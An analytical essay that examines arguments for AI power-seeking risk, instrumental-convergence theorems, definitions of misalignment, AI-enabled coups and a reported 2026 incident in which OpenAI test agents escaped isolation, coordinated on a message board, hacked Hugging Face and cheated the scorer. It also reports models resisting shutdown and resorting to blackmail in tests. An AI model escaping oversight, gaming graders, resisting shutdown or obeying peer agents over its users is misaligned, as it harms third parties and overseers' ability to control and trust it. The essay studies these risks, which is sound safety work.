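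Other critics make a similar point about people in general. The writer Maciej Ceglowski does so in his "Argument From My Roommate", and the psychologist Steven Pinker cites women as a counterexample to the idea that intelligent agents must become conquerors. Carlsmith answers that most people have roughly the same abilities as those around them and face laws, social pressure and moral constraints, so many forms of power are not worth seeking. He argues that most people will take power when it is as easy to get as the billion-dollar check.

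The check and the bank robbery both offer a lot of money at little risk, but only the robbery wrongs anyone. Carlsmith's example supports the claim that people seek power when they can get it easily. Thorstad's suggests that many of them still won't take it if doing so wrongs others. Which example better predicts how an AI system would behave depends on whether the system cares about wronging people, which neither example can show.

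A related objection is that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and AI systems won't share that history. Carlsmith replies that his argument is based on the usefulness of power, not on how humans behave. But he takes seriously the possibility that humans seek power partly because nothing in evolution aimed to prevent it, and that developers who do try to prevent it in AI systems might find it fairly easy.

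Thorstad's third claim is stronger than premises 3 and 4 require. Any misaligned power-seeking, however small, is enough for premise 3, and many systems that each took a little power could together do the damage premise 4 requires. Carlsmith's hypothesis also covers only systems that already pursue problematic objectives, so it doesn't apply to Thorstad himself, assuming his objectives aren't problematic.

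Thorstad replies to that last point that almost any system is misaligned to some degree. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would hardly destroy civilization to promote it. An argument for catastrophe needs systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or whose other goals could easily outweigh it, and examples of flawed training don't establish that systems will be like this. He cites a simple agent that was supposed to leave no dry tomatoes visible and put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. He thinks language models understand moral reasons too well to make mistakes like that on a grand scale. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why.

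The refusal is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the objection, but weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the means to act. Carlsmith had already drawn this distinction. He imagines people training sophisticated agents to get bananas in an environment where the agents have to understand humans. The agents might learn exactly what their trainers mean by good behavior, and behave well whenever bananas depend on it, while still caring only about bananas. Thorstad replies, fairly, that critics can't simply assume such a lack of moral motivation, but GPT-4o's answer doesn't rule it out.

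### Planners that never consider it

Garfinkel found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report. Carlsmith discusses Garfinkel's suggestion that a system might plan carefully and still never consider plans that involve seeking power. People seldom consider murder when they plan their week, perhaps because others have taught them not to. Training might do the same for AI systems, since developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they can observe, and perhaps also the thoughts that lead to it.

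Carlsmith accepts that this could happen and says it would be great news if such systems proved easy to make. But he points out that a system whose model of the world is accurate enough to represent what power would do for its goals would have to skip over that fact every time it mattered, which strikes him as "a delicate dance". He also thinks a simpler explanation for the murder example is that murder seldom helps people get what they want. In a violent and lawless place where it often did, he expects that people without much conscience would consider it much more often.

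This reply works best for a system that wants power and has merely learned not to think about it. But people who don't murder also disapprove of murder, as Carlsmith notes, and training might likewise give a system an objective that counts against seizing power. He concedes that it can be hard to distinguish a system that ignores a plan from one that rates the plan badly. If a system pursues a bad goal for years and never seeks power, a defender of the hypothesis could use the definitions to say that its objectives must have been unproblematic in the relevant respect, and then no evidence could count against the hypothesis. To keep it testable, someone has to decide which objectives count as problematic before seeing whether the system seeks power.

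Garfinkel has a broader doubt about the word "objectives". He describes a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and occasionally considers going to the gym but stays in. Such a person plans and is strategically aware. But describing the task of building a similar system as giving it the right objectives, he says, makes it sound like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object so that their forces cancel out. One badly placed rocket would send it flying. He doesn't think a couch potato's habits depend on such a fragile balance, and would rather discuss a system's behavior and the processes that shape it.

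In his reply to Garfinkel, Carlsmith says that a couch potato does have objectives, such as watching good movies and avoiding hassle, and would do some jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He argues that it is harder to build a couch potato that is also much better than humans at science, hacking and persuasion. Yet he grants that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes, and that it isn't hard to imagine improving their science without making them more power-hungry. This is a sizable concession because it allows advanced capability and strategic awareness to increase together without much change in how actively a system pursues power.

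### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues, whose formula for power averages over possible goals, proved several theorems about when keeping options open is optimal. Because these are mathematical proofs, they might seem to avoid these arguments about people. Thorstad restates two of the theorems in simplified form. Both assume the same finite world and discounted rewards as the formula, and an agent that always follows an optimal policy.

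The first theorem compares two states, s and s′. If every path the agent could follow from s′ has a counterpart starting from s, possibly after some states swap labels, then s has at least as much power as s′ in most cases. The second theorem compares two actions that lead into separate regions, neither of which the agent can reach by any other action. If one region contains a relabeled copy of the other in the same sense, entering it is at least as likely to be optimal in most cases. "Most" means roughly that, for any probabilities assigned to the possible reward functions, if one shuffles which state gets which reward, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor the region with more options as favor the other.

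To see how the counting works, suppose a grid controller can either accept permanent shutdown or stay on and settle permanently into one of three ways of running the grid. The four permanent outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the controller plans so far ahead that only the permanent outcome matters. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so staying on is best in the other 18.

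Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents that give enough weight to the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs this conjecture, and that the theorems give the argument too little support. Resisting shutdown is dangerous in an agent that is pursuing something terrible, but an agent can also resist shutdown and gather options in order to save the whales. Gallow adds that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

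Thorstad also uses the theorems to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If the grid controller can choose among 100 of these states as permanent outcomes, and has three others outside Dreamland, then the best outcome is in Dreamland in 100 of every 103 cases, or about 97% of the time. By the same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most controllers would now enter Dreamland without resisting.

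A defender could accept this, but then the danger has an easy technical fix. Or the defender could say that a sensible agent would see all these ways of counting sheep as much the same, and care about them no more than about being off. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, but if it is right, we can learn little about what the agent will do by counting states. I think this dilemma is serious for anyone who infers behavior from the theorems alone.

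The theorems also describe what most shuffled versions of an agent's rewards would favor, while the agent acts on the rewards it has. Thorstad gives the example of deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or to rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among these four options would favor a crime. But he isn't harmless by luck, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI system's values at random either, so whether training could easily have produced dangerous values depends on how it works, which the theorems don't model.

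The objection applies to the theorems and also to a similar argument about training that Carlsmith mentions. According to this argument, many different objectives would give a strategically aware system a reason to behave well until people deploy it, and only a few consist in wanting to behave well for its own sake, so we might expect training to produce one of the many. This argument also counts possible objectives, so it needs a reason to think training is about as likely to find one as another.

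In his 2024 paper, Thorstad raised further problems with several such theorems. The theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which capture only part of human thinking. They also assume almost nothing about the designers. At most, he says, the theorems show that designers should use some judgment when choosing a reward function.

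### A more general proof, with limits

Tarsney defends part of the idea without relying on discounted rewards. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events, and maximize the expected value of the final outcome. He treats an agent's power at any point as the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its values at random in a way that favors no outcome and rules out no set of values except indifference to everything.

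If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the option with the larger set. If the larger set contains only a relabeled copy of the smaller one, the agent is at least as likely to choose that option, but not always more likely.

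Suppose a grid controller cares about three outcomes: power for town A only, town B only, or both. With its present computers, it can make whichever outcome it chooses 50% likely, leaving 25% for each of the others. With better computers, it can raise that to 80%, leaving 10% each. The new set of lotteries surrounds the old one, so the controller will want the better computers however it ranks the outcomes. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected value rises from 0.625 to 0.85. To get the better computers, it would accept up to a 26% risk of its worst outcome.

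The result depends on how we describe the outcomes. If the controller also cares whether it got its computers honestly, "power for both towns after a theft" is a different outcome from "power for both towns". Stealing the computers makes the honest outcomes impossible, so the new set no longer includes the old one, and the proof doesn't apply. Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank has the same structure.

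Tarsney acknowledges that nearly every real choice gives up some possibilities to gain others, and he proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Carlsmith reached a similar view by a different route in 2024, saying that the argument becomes cleaner once takeover is very easy.

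### What experiments add

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to control blocks and ramps only as the game made them useful. The hiders began by blocking the entrances to their room, and they learned to take the ramp first only after the seekers had learned to get in with it. In another environment, the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes, and the hiders responded by locking every box and ramp in place. But Carlsmith notes that the researchers seem to have designed the game to see whether tool use would emerge. The agents had no competing goal of leaving the ramps alone, so the experiment can't show whether such a goal would have restrained them.

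The tests of language models described earlier come closer to the disputed question. Azarm and colleagues found little power-seeking in ordinary administrative work, while leading models often resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's scenarios. Carlsmith's prediction would lead us to expect this contrast, since it applies only where power would promote the objective, and extra access does little for a model creating a user account. But the studies used different tasks and models, and the blackmail scenarios removed the acceptable alternatives.

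In the shutdown experiments, GPT-5 stopped evading shutdown once the user's prompt told it to comply, even though staying on would still have helped it finish the math problems. The instruction was enough to stop the model from pursuing a useful form of power, at least when the stakes were trivial. These results support Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it will do.

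A better experiment would hold the task and instructions fixed and vary only how much unauthorized access would help. It would directly support the hypothesis if models took that access more often as it became more useful. Researchers could then train the models against some forms of power-seeking and test them on others.

### Where each assumption enters

| Assumption | Where it enters | Does the argument survive without it? | Evidence that would decide |
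|---|---|---|---|
| Power helps with most objectives | The definition of power | Yes, by naming particular resources instead | Whether money, access and computing power improve results across many tasks |
| A planner that can see an advantage will act on it | The definitions of planning and strategic awareness | Only with a separate argument about how learned behavior carries over to new situations | Whether systems take unauthorized access more often when it helps more |
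| Flawed objectives leave too little concern for people | The phrase "problematic objectives" | Premise 3 might, since minor power-seeking is enough; premise 4 is much harder to defend | How systems act when harming people pays and they can't tell that it is a test |
| Training won't remove the tendency | The phrase "by default" | No, because developers will train against power-seeking | Whether training against some forms also prevents others |
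| Some bad input will arrive | The step from the hypothesis to premises 3 and 4 | No | Records of real use, and forecasts of what systems will encounter |

The objection that Carlsmith assumes his conclusion is most accurate for the second row, where he says he built the prediction into his terms. If he took the prediction out of his definitions, it would still be an empirical claim that researchers can test. The next two rows probably matter more to the size of the risk, and definitions cannot settle them.

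Two of the reviewers, Garfinkel and Thorstad, put premise 3 at 15% and 0.1% respectively, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, though their doubts weren't only about instrumental convergence. If we substitute their figures and keep Carlsmith's other five, his total falls from about 5% to about 2% with Garfinkel's and about 0.01% with Thorstad's.

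## Whose intentions decide what counts as misaligned

Carlsmith counts behavior as misaligned only if the designers didn't intend it and it arises from problems with the system's objectives, and both conditions are harder to apply than they look.

Carlsmith deliberately measures an AI system against its designers' intentions, even though designers can have bad ones. He separates getting systems to behave as their designers intend from the broader challenge of making AI's effects on the world good and fair, most of which he leaves out of his report. Failing at the narrower task would make the broader one much harder, because even well-meaning designers couldn't rely on what they built. Intentions are also easier to agree about than ethics. For example, two engineers who disagree about politics can agree that nobody meant their grid controller to lock out its operators.

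As a result, calling a system "misaligned" doesn't mean it has acted wrongly. A system that faithfully helps a tyrant can be perfectly aligned, and one that refuses his order to bomb a city and keeps control of the bombers may be misaligned. In his 2025 essay on what it means to solve the alignment problem, Carlsmith grants that an AI might be justified in escaping human control even by human moral standards, and that its values might be better than those of a dictator it escaped from. In his 2021 argument, whether losing control would be bad comes up only in premise 6.

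### Foreseen, intended and wanted

AlphaGo's designers did not foresee every move it made, but at a higher level they still intended its strong play, because they had built it to find strong moves. Carlsmith credits this example to the researcher David Roodman. The designers of a grid controller would likewise be delighted if it kept both towns lit by rerouting power in a way that no engineer would have thought of.

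Designers can also foresee behavior without intending it. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, asked Carlsmith about a designer who thinks a system is likely to seek power in ways the designer doesn't want, but deploys it anyway. Carlsmith counts the power-seeking as unintended. He admits this isn't especially principled, and he isn't sure a principled line exists.

There is a good practical reason for his choice not to treat expected behavior as intended. Suppose two companies release identical systems, and both later take over servers that don't belong to them. The first company believed its system was harmless. The second expected a 30% chance of this behavior but released its system anyway to beat a competitor. If expecting the behavior made it intended, only the first company's system would count as misaligned. A developer could then keep its system from counting as misaligned just by expecting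 it to behave badly.

A rough test is whether the designers would think their plan had failed if the behavior never happened. AlphaGo's designers would have been disappointed if it had stopped finding strong moves, whereas the reckless company would be relieved if its system left other people's servers alone. The test is less helpful when designers profit from something they say they don't want. A company might deny intending customers to become dependent on its sales agent, even though it counts on that dependence in its revenue forecast.

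Sometimes the designers have no relevant intention. Carlsmith imagines a robot that reacts to an asteroid impact, an event its designers never considered. He suggests that in such cases it may be better to ask whether the behavior is unwanted, or would be if the designers thought about it. They might disagree about whether they wanted the robot to break into a pharmacy to get medicine for survivors, but they would probably agree that they didn't want it to seize the local power station and refuse to give it back.

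Carlsmith doesn't use "unwanted" throughout, because people want too many things. Someone might wish that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, played better, made them money on the stock market or helped them find love. The second half of the definition would exclude some of these complaints, since weak play comes from a lack of skill rather than a bad objective. But AlphaStar doesn't help anyone find love partly because its objective is to win at StarCraft. If "unwanted" replaced "unintended", AlphaStar could count as misaligned for having exactly the objective its designers gave it.

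### Faulty objectives and faulty beliefs

What a system does depends on what it believes as well as on what it is trying to achieve, so one mistake can have two quite different explanations. Suppose a grid controller has to decide during a storm whether to send power to town B. If the lines are sound, the town gets its electricity, and if they are down, the current damages equipment. Let *p* be the probability the controller gives to the lines being sound, let *w* be the value it places on lighting the town, and let the damage cost 1. The controller sends power only if

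*pw* > 1 − *p*

A controller that gives the town its proper weight (*w* = 1) but relies on a broken sensor (*p* = 0.1) compares 0.1 with 0.9 and cuts the town off. Another controller correctly estimates that the lines are probably sound (*p* = 0.9) but gives the town little weight (*w* = 0.05), so it compares 0.045 with 0.1 and also cuts the town off. Someone who sees only the blackout can't tell which controller caused it. When engineers repair the sensor and *p* rises to 0.9, the first controller compares 0.9 with 0.1 and reconnects the town.

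This is why it helps to correct a false belief and see whether the behavior changes, as suggested earlier. But that test can mislead: a burglar who learns that a house contains no jewelry may go home, and we wouldn't conclude that his only fault was a mistaken belief about jewelry. A better test is whether the designers would approve of the behavior if the belief were true. Cutting off town B would be right if the lines to it really were down, but the burglary would still be wrong if the house were full of jewelry.

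The same question helps with Christiano's puzzle about a trading system. The system buys a stock because of a false forecast, and given that forecast, its owners would be better off if it were trying to lose money. If the forecast had been right, they would have wanted it to buy the stock, so the fault is in the forecast.

Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous method for distinguishing problems with objectives from problems with beliefs, and this question doesn't provide one. He also doubts that the distinction is always deep. Objectives can influence beliefs. For example, a system that badly wants to go ahead may be too quick to believe that it has permission, so its false belief is partly a product of its objective. Training can also blur the two. If developers reward a system whenever it reports that a job is done, it may learn to care about making such reports, or to believe too easily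 that jobs are done.

### When the makers want their system to seize power

The definition excludes an AI system that seizes power because its makers want it to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that this is a serious danger in its own right. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for taking over a country, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters and warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

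A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. Davidson and colleagues worry that leaders could replace those people with an AI workforce loyal only to the leaders. A few people might also have sole access to the most dangerous capabilities, or give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.

If a president orders an AI general to arrest the members of parliament and it obeys, it has done what it was built to do, assuming its designers meant it to obey the president. Premises 3 and 4 don't cover this case, even though the country has lost its democracy. Carlsmith's essay includes a similar example, in which a dictator's AI general conquers another country as the dictator intended. This becomes the kind of problem he is concerned with if the general ignores the dictator's instructions or won't hand back the army. A coup could easily give an AI the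 chance to do this, since the plotters would have to trust it with a great deal of force and would have few people left to restrain it.

Secret loyalties are harder to classify. Suppose that 300 engineers build a military system to obey the elected government, but five of them secretly train it to obey them instead in a crisis, and it later carries out a coup on their behalf. If the five count as the designers, the coup is intended and the system isn't misaligned. If the whole project counts as the designer, the coup is misaligned power-seeking, because it is unintended and results from an objective that almost nobody approved. In 2021 Carlsmith wrote of aligning AI with the intentions of "some human designer or set of designers", which doesn't specify which set counts.

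The label makes no difference to the audits that Davidson and colleagues recommend, because auditors would look for the same hidden objective either way. It matters more for other remedies, because techniques that make a system reliably do what its designer wants would also help the five engineers. Davidson and colleagues therefore also propose sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and setting rules against misuse. Some of these measures would limit a small group even if its system worked exactly as the group intended.

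### "Gone rogue" and written intentions

By 2025, Carlsmith was using a slightly different test. He says an AI has "gone rogue" if it engages in power-seeking behaviors such as resisting shutdown, ignoring human instructions or acquiring unauthorized resources, and "neither the user nor the designer" intended it to. This test adds the user's intentions, which the 2021 definition left out, and drops the requirement that the behavior come from problems with the system's objectives.

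| Case | Misaligned power-seeking (2021)? | Gone rogue (2025)? |
|---|---|---|
| A user has an agent hack a rival, against its designers' wishes | Yes, if the agent's objectives are at fault | No, because the user intended it |
| An AI general refuses to hand back a dictator's army | Yes, if its objectives are at fault | Yes |
| Five engineers plant a secret loyalty and the system stages a coup for them | Depends on who counts as the designers | No, if any one designer's intention is enough |
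| An agent takes over servers because it wrongly believes its owner rented them | No, because the fault is a false belief | Yes, if taken literally |

The new definition covers fewer cases of users misusing an AI, which suits an essay about humans losing control to AI systems. It also covers more honest mistakes by an AI, which is practical because people can recognize rogue behavior without first working out what the system believed.

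Anyone judging whether a model is misaligned has to know what the user and the designer intended. Some developers now write down their intentions, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution. These documents make it harder for a company to claim after the fact that it meant its model to do something alarming, and they give outsiders a standard to compare the model with.

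But the wording of such a document may not match what its writers had in mind. Carlsmith imagines a document that implies an AI should lie about its safety-relevant properties when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. The writers never considered this situation, and the AI does what the wording implies. He compares asking what they intended to asking what the American founders intended for a technology they never imagined.

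Other cases are easy. If the wording implied that the AI should start killing everyone, the writers would obviously not want that. Carlsmith thinks it is often enough to prevent behavior that users or designers would strongly reject "after only a bit of reflection". He expects unclear cases to matter less in general, though he allows that some might matter enormously. For those, people would have to decide in advance what they want, or build AIs that can work out what people would have decided.

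### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test of how well several of the company's models could exploit software flaws, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into an application that someone was running on Modal, a cloud platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the agents were copies of an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release.

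For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and, with AI assistance, analyzed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

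OpenAI didn't intend any of this, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. Grace's designer is more reckless than OpenAI, because that designer expects the power-seeking and deploys anyway. On Carlsmith's rule, the behavior at OpenAI would count as unintended even if everyone there had expected it.

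Taking credentials and gaining control of servers are also forms of power-seeking, and the agents had a reason for both. Many had tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as wanting access to or information about the program that would grade them, called the scorer. It also classified 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

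The remaining question is whether the agents' objectives were at fault. Ambiguous instructions can't explain much of what happened, because the instructions clearly limited each agent to exploiting one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts to see how the agents viewed their actions, and found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. They saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. This is evidence against a suggestion in Fortune (2026) in late July that the models might not have thought of their actions as cheating, but the sample is small. Even if it was random, finding no such agent among 30 would rule out only rates above about 10%, so as many as 70 of the 700 could have thought the hacking was part of the task.

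An agent that believed it was in a simulation would have a better excuse, because it might think that Hugging Face's servers were replicas and that breaking in hurt nobody. The agents knew they were taking a test and thought constantly about how the scorer worked, but an agent can know this without believing that everything it touches is fake. Some of the reasoning OpenAI quotes describes Hugging Face as a third party, and one agent wrote that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm".

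The agents did have one important false belief. Most of them had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they thought the scorer would check how they got them. It didn't, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. Correcting this belief might have prevented most of the attack. But even if the scorer had checked, OpenAI wouldn't have wanted its agents to break into another company to learn how to fool the scorer. Like the burglar's belief about jewelry, the false belief explains why the agents acted as they did, but it doesn't make their objectives any better.

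The messages the agents sent one another are harder to assess. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its user hadn't asked for that. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant one treated this as authorization and continued. Continuing would have been fine if everyone concerned had given permission, so this looks like a mistake about who can give orders. OpenAI trains agents to work together in some settings, which may explain the mistake. Agents also obeyed when other agents told them not to act. When one asked whether it should email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent didn't send the email. On the other hand, the hesitant agent had just written down why running the code was wrong, and "GO" didn't address that objection. The agent may have accepted the permission because it wanted to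 continue.

Other agents didn't wait for permission. One recognized that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The best explanation for why some agents knowingly crossed the limit is that their objectives were faulty, giving it too little weight compared with passing the test or helping their peers. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They mostly tried to hide cheating from the automated scorer, so their objectives were probably narrower than a general wish to escape human control.

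OpenAI's findings about training also point to the model's objectives as a cause. Complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the tests.

The message board also exposes a gap in Carlsmith's definition of an input, which covers only information that arrives through channels the designers intended. OpenAI had given the agents access to the software service that they turned into a message board, but not so that they could talk to each other. Carlsmith mentions such edge cases but sets them aside. If the messages weren't inputs, whatever the agents did in response to them would not count against their practical alignment, which would be a very odd conclusion about a break-in. It makes more sense to count the messages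 as inputs, since the agents read them with tools that OpenAI provided.

More evidence could make the diagnosis firmer. The Decoder lists what METR thinks a full investigation should establish, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to leave both questions out. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. That bias would tend to make the agents look more innocent, so it probably doesn't explain the evidence that they knew they were out of bounds.

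After the incident, OpenAI found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. As with the shutdown experiments, we can't tell from this result alone whether the change corrected a misunderstanding or outweighed a bad objective.

Researchers could separate the explanations by repeating the test with one correction at a time. They could tell some agents that the scorer doesn't check how they got their answers, tell others that the outside servers belong to a real company, and tell others that messages from peers carry no authority. If the last correction stopped the break-ins, OpenAI would mainly need to change whom its agents trust. If agents still broke in after receiving all three, it would be very hard to attribute the break-ins to a false belief. Nobody could safely run this experiment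 on a real company's servers, so the researchers would have to use replicas and convince the agents that the replicas were real. An agent that recognized a replica might behave well only because it suspected a test.

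## Whether the inputs a system will meet can be known in advance

Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were responding to messages that OpenAI never expected them to receive. Practical PS-alignment covers only the inputs a system will actually receive, so developers who rely on it have to predict or control those inputs. This is difficult because the inputs depend on events, other people and the system's own actions after it leaves the laboratory.

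### Why the inputs keep changing

Some changes in a system's inputs are not caused by the system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a program that learned to predict car crashes from summer data and is then used when roads are snowy. A grid controller trained before electric cars became common would have a similar problem. Developers can often prepare for changes like these, since winter comes every year and a utility can look up electric car sales.

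Inputs are harder to prepare for when people are looking for a system's weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argued that even the most advanced systems of the time, including programs that played board games at a superhuman level, were vulnerable to inputs designed to make them fail. Good average performance is poor evidence of how a system will handle such inputs, because attackers don't pick them at random. Carlsmith made a related point in 2025 about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Developers can recognize the bad behavior, and the models are capable of behaving well, but developers still struggle to make them do so reliably.

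A system's own actions also affect the inputs it receives next. Krueger and colleagues call this "auto-induced distributional shift" and cite a medical model that rated pneumonia as less risky for patients with asthma. The risk was lower only because doctors already treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the prediction to justify treating them less aggressively, the prediction would have become false. The effect can also be good. A working collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents the crash it predicted.

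Carlsmith thinks it is easier to control what a system learns to do if its weights stay fixed, but people may want systems that learn on the job and remember earlier events. Testers then have to consider whole histories of inputs. If a grid controller receives one of 1,000 possible reports each day and remembers them all, there are 10⁹⁰ possible histories for a 30-day month, far more than anyone could test.

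Finally, deployment is itself a change that a system might detect, since a controller can cut off people's electricity only once it is connected to the grid rather than a simulator.

### Inputs that depend on the system

Earlier, B stood for a system's bad inputs and R for the inputs it will receive. Both depend on the system's policy, π, which is the rule that determines what it does given everything it has seen. R also depends on the environment, E. The system is practically PS-aligned if

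B(π) ∩ R(π, E) = ∅

Practical alignment is therefore a property of the policy and the environment together, and engineers who fix a system also change the inputs it will receive. Suppose they record every input a grid controller gets for a year and retrain it until it behaves well on all of them. The new controller cuts power to factories at busy times, so the factories install batteries and offer to sell electricity back. The controller now has to respond to offers that aren't in the record, and its good behavior on the old policy's inputs doesn't show that it will handle them safely.

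In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study a simpler version of this problem mathematically. They call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their model, D(θ) is the data that results from using a predictor with settings θ. A predictor is *performatively stable* if it is the best predictor for the data its use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

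One of their examples, a biased coin, also applies to loans. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast a 50% default rate, and each percentage point the forecast rises above 50% adds 0.2 points to the actual rate. The bank first forecasts 70%, then retrains on the latest results.

| Forecast | Default rate it produces |
|---|---|
| 70% | 74% |
| 74% | 74.8% |
| 74.8% | 74.96% |
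| 75% (stable point) | 75% |
| 83.3% (lowest error) | 76.7% |

Retraining leads to the stable forecast of 75%, which exactly matches the default rate, partly because the forecast itself affects how many customers default. In the last row, the bank minimizes its average squared error while counting the effect of its own forecast, and so should forecast 83.3%. That is higher than the resulting default rate, but it pushes more customers into default, and a group that nearly always defaults is easier to predict.

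Some problems have no stable point. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a traffic jam there, and all take it whenever the app predicts that it will be clear. Every retraining then reverses the prediction, and the new prediction is also wrong. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the data changes little enough when the predictor changes and the measure of error has a suitable shape. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

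The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes extensions to several learners that retrain at once and to models trained partly on their own output. Retraining a model on its own output stabilizes if the share of generated data is small enough. Otherwise the outcome may be worse, since repeated training on generated text can make a model degenerate (*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, 2026).

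These results show that prediction can work despite circularity. But they concern average error, and a stable predictor can still do badly on rare inputs. A single bad input is enough to make a system practically PS-misaligned. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same predictor twice produces the same data both times, an assumption that fails if attackers keep learning between releases.

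### Systems that learn to change their own inputs

The bank never finds the 83.3% forecast because it treats the latest data as given each time it retrains. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning system would discover that it could do better by changing its inputs.

Researchers built two very simple tests. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess is zero for both. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, intending that it never cooperate.

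Ordinary training methods passed both tests. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, often made the learners fail when the population was large. Their goal hadn't changed, but the selection process favored learners that had made their own future easier. Q-learning, a standard method, also failed the second test without this selection in three of five runs, cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

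Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called "context swapping", which moves the learners among copies of the environment. A learner that gives something up doesn't get the later benefit, because another learner has taken its place. This reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly normal levels in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent selection.

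They also simulated a news service in which reading about a topic makes users more interested in it, and users who dislike the top article tend to leave. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and more. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Context swapping didn't work well here.

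The researchers designed these environments so that the systems could shift their inputs, as they acknowledge, so we can't infer from the experiments how common the problem is in real products. But the experiments show that changing the training method can alter which inputs a system brings about, even if the goal stays the same and the system doesn't plan.

A strategically aware system might deliberately change the inputs it will meet. It could steer its operators into giving it control of more power stations so that it can later lock them out. This is less of a problem for the practical standard than it may seem, because the steering is already misaligned power-seeking. The first bad input is whatever prompted the system to start steering, and people might catch the problem then. Unplanned drift is harder to catch because no single step is an attempt to gain power.

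### The first real chance to take over

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first situation in which an AI could succeed in taking over will differ from every situation in which people tested it. A test in which a takeover could succeed would carry the real danger, so a safe test has to leave out the feature that matters most, and better data collection can't remove this difference.

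Carlsmith accepts much of this, as his phrase "generalization without room for mistakes" suggests. In the 2025 essay that uses the phrase, he adds that some inputs would be safe to test but developers can't yet produce them. For example, they can't currently find out how an AI would behave if someone had really cured cancer or factored RSA-2048.

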